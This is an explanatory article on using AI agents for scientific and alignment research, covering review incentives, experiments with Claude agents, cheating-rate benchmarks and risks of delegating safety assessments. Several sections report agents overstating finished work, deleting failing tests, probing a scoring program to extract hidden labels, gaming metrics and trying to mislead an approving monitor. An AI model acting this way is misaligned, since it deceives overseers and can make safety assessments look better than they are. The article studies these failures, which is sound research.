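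Authors are indifferent between exploratory research and writing for acceptance when −0.2 + 0.5y = 0, so their threshold is y* = 0.4. Reviewers are indifferent between careful and superficial reviewing when −0.3 + 0.5x = 0, so theirs is x* = 0.6. If both shares are below their thresholds, exploratory research and careful reviewing reinforce each other until nearly everyone chooses them. If both are above, writing for acceptance and superficial reviewing take over. These two outcomes are the game's stable states, because a small change in either share soon reverses itself.

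When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on which group changes first. With these values and equal speeds (ρ = 1), the line x + y = 1 separates the outcomes. On that line, x and y change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the community stays on the line and approaches the point where x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. Any push off the line, however small, moves the community towards one of the stable states.

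| Authors writing for acceptance (x) | Superficial reviews (y) | Author's gain | Reviewer's gain | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | −0.05 | −0.05 | Exploratory research, careful reviews |
| 70% | 20% | −0.10 | +0.05 | Exploratory research, careful reviews |
| 70% | 35% | −0.025 | +0.05 | Writing for acceptance, superficial reviews |
| 70% | 50% | +0.05 | +0.05 | Writing for acceptance, superficial reviews |

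In the third row, authors still do better with exploratory research at the start. But reviewers adopt shortcuts faster than authors stop writing for acceptance, and once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, authors do better by writing for acceptance.

A conference could break the loop by paying for careful audits of a random share, a, of papers and using the audits to decide whether to accept those papers. The author's gain then becomes α + β(1 − a)y. In this setting, auditing more than 60% of papers makes exploratory research the better choice even if every other review is superficial. The conference could instead reward each careful review by more than 0.2, which is more than a reviewer can gain from a shortcut. Either policy could end once x + y falls below 1.

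These results come from a model whose values Liu and colleagues chose for illustration, not from data on real conferences. They also assume the harm to science. In their example, the number of accepted papers stays the same while their total value falls by 40%, because they set the value of an acceptance-oriented paper at 0.6 and that of an exploratory one at 1. When they set the first value at 1.2, the same change in behaviour benefits science. The loop also requires β and κ to be positive. If a conference can recruit enough extra reviewers, or if new tools make claims easier to check, papers that are easier to produce need not lead to worse reviewing.

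Nothing in the game requires AI, and human scientists have long had the same incentives. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards for publication spread weak methods without anyone intending to cheat, and an experiment in which human evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Human papers also contain many numerical errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automatic check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The audits of AI-written papers had no human comparison group, so they cannot show whether people would have done better on the same tasks.

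### Research with an outside test

AI research has a much better record when a program or experiment, rather than a reader, determines whether the result is right. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch produced new mathematical results. In formal mathematics, proof-checking software can serve as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve similarly improves programs through repeated tests designed for each task. In biology, a system called Robin proposes possible drugs, human researchers test them in the laboratory, and the results guide its next proposals.

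The acceptance of AI-written papers is a different kind of milestone from these successes. In an early case, the second version of the AI Scientist had a paper accepted at an ICLR workshop in 2025. The same year, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by a system called Zochi. The paper ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions, though people checked Zochi's work at several stages. Acceptance shows that a paper convinced its reviewers, but they might also have accepted it with one of the hidden faults that Luo and colleagues describe.

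Even a physical test depends on how researchers interpret it. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

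## AI agents working on alignment experiments

Some alignment researchers already give AI agents whole projects, from building a dataset to writing up the results. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described doing this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). Projects often seemed to be going well until he found that the agents had done much less than they had reported.

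### An unfinished replication

One of Greenblatt's projects was to reproduce the paper on the *reversal curse*, the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". For example, a model may correctly name a singer's mother but fail to name the singer when given the mother's name. Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that it was working on its own and should be thorough. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than he had asked, without mentioning this in its report.

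A gap like this can change what a result means. Suppose an agent trains a model on invented facts of the form "A is B", finds that it can't answer questions that go from B to A, and doesn't test it on questions that go from A to B. The result looks like the reversal curse, but the model may never have learned the facts. In alignment work, an unreported gap could make a safety assessment too favourable.

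The agents tended to skip the parts of the work that they were most likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. Their reports contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks. If they mentioned a skipped part at all, they usually did so in a limitations section, without making clear that they had left it out.

Greenblatt describes asking Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could switch between tasks while waiting and stop when interrupted. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, and nothing could interrupt it. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, the agent said it hadn't.

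### AI reviewers

Greenblatt also had separate agents review the work. If he told them not to trust existing descriptions, they usually described simple projects accurately. On harder projects, the write-up sometimes convinced them that an agent had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a reviewer objected that something was missing, the agent that did the work might call it future work or blame a time limit that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted this.

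Opus 4.6 often cheated on very hard tasks that had no clear automatic score, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. In one project, several agents worked separately to raise the same number, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches. That agent didn't clearly say in its summary that one approach was cheating, so he wasted time tuning the combination. When he asked about cheating, the agent identified it immediately.

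Runs in which agents cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of progress. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he had several agents attempt a task and kept the best attempt. One would expect this if the reviewer sometimes prefers a convincing failure to an honest partial success. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if its agents had already used regular reviews to decide what to do next.

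He tried several remedies. One was a program that did not let an agent stop until it stated that it had worked through a checklist, but agents sometimes stated this when they had not. A combination of measures fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but made the work slower and more bloated.

### Bad incentives or bad judgement

Greenblatt attributes the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards work that looks successful when the real result is hard to grade. He thinks the models have learned habits that make their work look good, not that they are deliberately sabotaging it. Another possible explanation is that the models cannot tell how bad their work is. An agent that quietly relaxed the conditions of a hard problem, for instance, may not have understood why those conditions mattered. Greenblatt thinks both causes contribute and that many cases are hard to classify.

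His best evidence against simple inability is that a model usually admits it has not finished when he asks, "did you complete the full instructions?" But the question may also make the model check something it had not considered. In another case, an agent wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but their wording revealed an intermediate answer. The agent showed him a neat sample without comment, then spotted the problem as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. Asking can also bias the answer, since agents he asked to look for issues sometimes assumed there must be one.

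A fairer test would be to ask a model the same question after finished and unfinished jobs. If the model could tell them apart but still reported unfinished jobs as finished, inability would not explain the false reports. A second test would be to change the training reward without improving the model's ability to judge its work, and measure whether false reports became rarer. The penalties in the Old Bailey experiment worked this way and made forbidden tactics rarer.

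An agent's reasoning can sometimes show whether a single inaccurate report was due to missing information. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted a failing test and noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its report listed the tests as converted. The agent clearly had the information it needed to write an accurate report.

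Models do not always admit what they have done, either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Greenblatt's account is one user's experience. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he expects problems to be less common in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. People told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less but was less capable on vaguely specified tasks. In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a leading obstacle, within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts account for people giving models harder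 tasks as the models improve. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

### A research problem with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents an alignment problem with an automatic score, so no reviewer needed to judge progress, at least while the agents were working. The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels examples for a stronger model to learn from. The weak model makes mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to outperform it. This resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

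The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% using only the teacher's labels recovers 5 of the 20 percentage points in that gap, so it scores 0.25.

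The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents had separate workspaces but shared findings and code. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

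Each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, well short of the 0.97 they reached with them. Having to follow a fixed sequence of research steps also made them less effective. The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair, since the agents worked far more hours and could invent methods.

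One of their methods, which scored 0.78, compared the teacher's labels with the strong model's guesses and estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of examples. It then replaced each label with a probability and trained the strong model on these probabilities. Finally, it used the model's improved guesses to estimate the teacher's errors again.

### How the agents gamed the score

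The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- **Extracting answers.** They changed one prediction, left the others alone and saw whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
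- **Choosing lucky runs.** In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random settings, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- **Using patterns in the data.** In a mathematics task, the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so an agent told the strong model to choose it and ignored the teacher. In a coding task, agents grouped solutions by which model had written them, because some groups contained more correct solutions.
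- **Running the code.** Agents also wrote and ran tests to find out which solutions worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

The researchers predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. A limit on submissions helped only when it was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. They also used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But the agents received scores on the test data throughout, so the best result probably includes some luck, as in the example of a paper that reports only the best of 20 methods.

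Testing a method on a different problem is a better check. The researchers adapted two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding by changing their settings but not their design. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were less accurate on coding.

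The researchers then took the method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting guesses from the model was too simple. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but other methods scored up to 0.97, and the researchers did not try those on Sonnet 4.

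### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed on each benchmark:

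score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, while this formula gives 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on any one benchmark scores zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities.

The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on another benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains also carried over to larger models and nearly always appeared when an AI auditor tested the models in open-ended conversations.

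For seven of the problems, 28 alignment researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. They also caution that the results may not extend to research without a measurable outcome.

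An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

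In a smaller trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The agent's best dataset closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been trying to improve its results on that kind of audit, so the comparison may overstate the dataset's quality.

Both experiments let agents build on one another's work, which can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on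 new problems (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). Chen and colleagues found far less cheating, perhaps because a monitor had to approve each method's code before the agent could receive a score.

### Measured rates

Anthropic's spring 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. The figures below, from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, show the share of attempts in which a model tried to cheat the tests.

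| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was as likely to cheat as its predecessors but much better at following an instruction not to. In a similar test with impossible tasks on a graphical interface, however, the instruction raised Opus 4.6's cheating rate from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to the notes in *Reward Hacking*.

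The measured cheating rate also depends heavily on the task and the audit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported on 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, accounted for 37.1% of passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding passes obtained by cheating. The strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though warnings increased it in four models. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

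False claims of success are less common in everyday programming, where users mostly set tasks that an agent can complete honestly. In August 2026, Zhang reported severe cases in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. This figure excludes milder exaggeration.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare 20 models on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's results with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

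| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

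In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or rarer attempts at illegitimate access. This is compatible with Gray Swan's 14.1%, which is the share of test runs that included any cheating, because Anthropic counted a narrower set of actions and measured them as a share of all outputs in internal use.

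### What the tests leave out

To count cheating, a tester has to define it in advance and recognise it afterwards. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Anyone who reads the record can see what went wrong. But deciding whether an agent has done a vaguely specified research project properly may take an expert days, so these rates are weak evidence about the behaviour Greenblatt described. Even on well-defined tasks, the UK AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases.

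A falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks may also be misleading. Greenblatt saw the most trouble on tasks near the limit of a model's abilities. A new model may therefore cheat less on last year's tasks because it can now complete them honestly, but still cheat on the harder work people give it.

A model that rarely cheats can still write inaccurate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but most of its papers failed the integrity check in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

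## The plan to hand alignment research to AI

In the projects described so far, people chose what the AI agents worked on and decided what the results meant. A leading proposal for keeping much more capable AI systems safe is to let agents gradually take over those jobs too.

The main reason to hand alignment research to AI is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up once AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable. He adds that people could build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, then get its help working out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In his view, building the first AI is probably much easier than working out how to align a superintelligence without its help.

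Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. Developers start with Agent 0 and confirm that it is not *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own objective. Agent 0 and human researchers then develop alignment methods for its successor, Agent 1, and collect evidence about whether they worked. They use this evidence to produce a safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and it helps to assess Agent 2. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can handle the research.

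People delegate more at each step. Early on, agents run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people set the direction and write the assessment. Later, agents propose the research ideas, invent the measures of success and write more of the assessments. People then act more like a funding body reading the results of a grant.

A small risk at each handover can add up. If each handover had an independent 2% chance of letting a misaligned agent through, the chance of this happening at least once in ten handovers would be about 18%. The misaligned agent would then help produce the evidence about its successor.

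### How far delegation has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic's Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and AI collaborated with people on more than 90%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

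About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions that month. The screening can stop forbidden actions, but it is not designed to detect when an agent has drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

The 26% covers all AI research, most of which is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and 12% of its computing power for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

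Agents are also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as "least certain" about whether anyone could solve alignment if AI systems fully took over their own improvement. Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood.

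### How an assessment can be wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues ask how honest agents could still lead developers to believe a misaligned AI is safe and deploy it. They set aside the cases where the plan fails because Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

The argument starts from the premise that researchers have no safe, direct way to test whether a new model would cause serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then decide how much a good result on these substitutes reveals about the new model.

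That decision is a hard-to-check task. People can easily judge some things without clear criteria, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but they have often been wrong for a long time about what a body of research shows. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in alignment. Routine work also involves such decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret what the model did and what to report. A mistake in any of these choices can make the model look safer than it is.

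If developers train agents on human judgements that contain systematic errors, the agents will learn to make the same errors. Reviewers who share those misjudgements will then tend to approve the agents' work. Because people may not notice the errors until after deployment, the agents have to get these judgements right the first time.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. They cite overselling and cheating in current models as evidence that agents already make such errors. In one test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but their prediction is about harder work and more capable agents, for which there is little direct evidence.

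### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too, and their reviewers miss some of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of the mistakes in alignment research done by AI.

The best supported is optimisation pressure. Human researchers also want approval, but training optimises AI systems for it far more intensively. The errors that remain are therefore more likely to be ones reviewers miss, as raters missed errors in the RLHF experiment.

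Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it may realise it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then little evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Models can also pick up on much subtler clues, such as who wrote a text, which a human reviewer would not think to check. But strange mistakes can also be easier to notice, so the argument that they are harder to catch is less convincing as a general rule. A human prosecutor would be unlikely to invent surveillance footage for an Old Bailey trial held before surveillance cameras existed, but anyone who knew the trial's date would notice the mistake.

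AI researchers' mistakes are also likely to be more correlated than human researchers' mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model share weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and may all have the same blind spot. Human researchers share biases too, but they have more varied backgrounds and more varied reasons to disagree.

The volume of research makes this worse. Agents can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. When an assessment is based on hundreds of papers, connections between them can also go unnoticed.

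Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in enormous amounts of data. A reviewer could not find an error in such an argument even with unlimited time. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it matters mainly in the later stages of the plan.

Errors could spread further once agents choose how to measure success. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people invented the score that the agents were trying to raise, and they could recognise several ways the agents gamed it. If agents invent a score with a subtle flaw, every later project that uses it will inherit the flaw.

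### Ten favourable papers

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The papers might all assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Suppose that before reading the ten papers, the developers think the new agent is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Suppose also that each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the agent is safe and a 45% chance if it is not, and that all ten results are favourable.

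A favourable result is twice as likely from a safe agent, so each one doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

risk = 1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case each paper has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the agent is safe. The probability of ten favourable results from a safe agent is still 0.9¹⁰. From an unsafe agent it is

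0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.201 × 0.9¹⁰

The factor 0.9¹⁰ cancels when the developers compare the two possibilities:

risk ≈ 0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

The developers who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170. More papers of the same kind would not help much:

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false |
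|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

A single favourable paper that does not depend on the assumption would reduce the risk from 17% to 9%, more than any number of further papers that depend on it could. Unanimous results should also make the developers more suspicious of the assumption. If it is false, ten favourable results are likely whatever the agent is like, so seeing them raises the probability that it is false from 20% to 33%.

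The answer depends heavily on the 20%, which is a matter of judgement. If the assumption had only a 1% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.1%. That is much lower, but still 11 times the figure for independent papers.

Real dependencies between papers are harder to find than an assumption that all ten state openly. They can come from the agents, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common methods. Checking the papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of each other, and paper C is wrong exactly when only one of them is wrong. Any two of the papers are then independent, but anyone who knows whether two of them are wrong can work out whether the third is.

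Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training (*gradient hacking*), the results of every paper that assumed it couldn't may become invalid at once.

The developers could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues mention another option, a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram that assigns probabilities to claims and shows how they depend on one another. Engineers have proposed using such networks in safety cases for other technologies. The networks make known dependencies easier to handle, but someone still has to think of a dependency before adding it.

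### Assessments that people have already made

Limited evidence is hard to judge, even for people with good access to it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

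METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could replace researchers. The conclusion may still be true, but the staff surveyed worked at the same company with the same model, so their answers were probably less informative than 16 independent opinions.

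Outside review has limits too. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts who might have noticed a mistake in METR's reasoning could not examine the redacted evidence.

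Both reviews were about how much AI speeds up research, which is arguably easier to measure than whether a model is scheming.

### The earlier argument about "slop"

Two alignment researchers made a less formal version of this argument in early 2025. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* criticized work on stopping AI systems from deliberately subverting their developers. Wentworth thought that a greater danger was "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In the scenario he considered most typical, a laboratory asks an early, very useful AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, and the laboratory cannot test the solution without building the superintelligence. The laboratory wrongly believes that it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

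Wentworth also described several variations. The AI might flatter the alignment team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. If the team asks for evidence that a proposal will work, the AI might supply arguments with subtle flaws, because persuading these particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. Or the team might correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, but forget that it can still be wrong. Wentworth ranked these dangers by personal judgement, not from data.

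Abram Demski developed the idea in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* from his own attempts to use AI in mathematical research. The models often gave him proofs that looked plausible but assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and the errors in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took him longer to catch. He concluded that the models' ability to convince was growing faster than their accuracy. Those models are now long out of date, and proof-checking software can catch this kind of mistake, but most alignment research has no equivalent.

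### Whether slop is just weak AI

One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop simply does not work very well. If its ideas about safety sound good but fail, its ideas for making AI more capable should fail too. Such an AI could not help build a superintelligence, so it would do less harm than Demski feared.

Demski replied that the important difference is between short-term and long-term effects. A laboratory can quickly test whether proposed improvements make a model better at some task, discard those that fail, and train the AI on the results. It has no quick test for what those improvements will lead to several generations later. An AI could therefore become very good at finding changes that work now while remaining bad at predicting their long-term consequences. This applies to capabilities research as well, but safety depends more on long-term effects.

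Demski had watched a software developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The developer found it magical on a few simple examples, but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and decided that the tool worked best on the kind of example people try first. Demski expected later tools to impress their users for days or weeks, and worried about cases where disappointment would come only after months or years.

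The results from the previous section fit his reply better than they fit the objection. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed human researchers on an alignment problem that was scored automatically, but Greenblatt found that the same model often cheated on very hard tasks that had no automatic score. The projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it does show that a model that does well when results are quick to measure can still be unreliable when they aren't.

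The same reader also doubted that it matters whether an AI that fails to solve alignment produces a convincing mistake or says "I don't know", because people would build a superintelligence either way. Demski accepted that his argument depends on laboratories responding differently to the two answers. More honest AI would help much less if they would go ahead even when their own AI said it did not know how to make the next system safe. The reader also argued that making AI less prone to slop would bring a dangerous superintelligence closer, since both require the same general improvements in understanding. Demski agreed that such work would probably speed up capabilities but thought that fewer mistakes along the way could be worth it.

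### Whether commercial pressure will fix evaluation

Like alignment researchers, companies that use AI to design products, plan their business or look for cancer treatments need to evaluate its work, because they lose out if the results are only superficially good. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into better evaluation, which should also benefit alignment research. Until they succeed, the difficulty of evaluating AI work should also slow down the automation of capabilities research.

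He sees two limits to this reassurance. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so a level of reliability that is good enough for a business may be too low for a safety assessment. The solutions may also come too late, because AI might automate capabilities research before it can do most other science well. Very capable systems could then arrive before anyone has good ways to evaluate alignment work.

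Alignment research may also be harder to evaluate than most commercial work, though Carlsmith thinks this depends on the kind of research. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. People have a good record of judging such work, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it.

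He is more worried about what he calls *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and experts in both often disagree for a long time. In alignment, conceptual work includes overall strategies, descriptions of possible dangers and some of the reasoning in a safety assessment.

This leaves room for a partial version of the plan. Agents could first run many experiments, including tests of ways to oversee AI, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust agents with conceptual work. Carlsmith suspects that people can build the first AI at the level of a top alignment researcher without major conceptual advances of this kind. However, he agrees that someone must still combine the experimental evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and that this is partly conceptual.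 The problem of the ten papers therefore remains even if he is right about experiments.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents to make judgements that people cannot reliably grade. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers and hope that the ability carries over, which researchers call *generalisation*.

For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They cannot easily grade the design, but they can ask the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and compare its predictions with the actual results. An agent that learns to predict these results well may understand what makes models behave honestly.

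However, the agent may learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests do not measure honesty well, predicting their results perfectly will not make the agent better at detecting dishonesty. To find out whether the training worked, the developers would have to grade the experiments the agent designs, which they could not do to begin with.

Models already do well at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, which some people find reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues consider success at writing weak evidence that training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement about alignment, because people can recognise good writing and so ordinary feedback works for it. They are less worried that a model will lose an ability when it moves from training to real use, partly because developers can keep training it on new cases.

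A theory of generalisation could solve the problem by predicting when an ability will carry over, but no existing theory is reliable enough.

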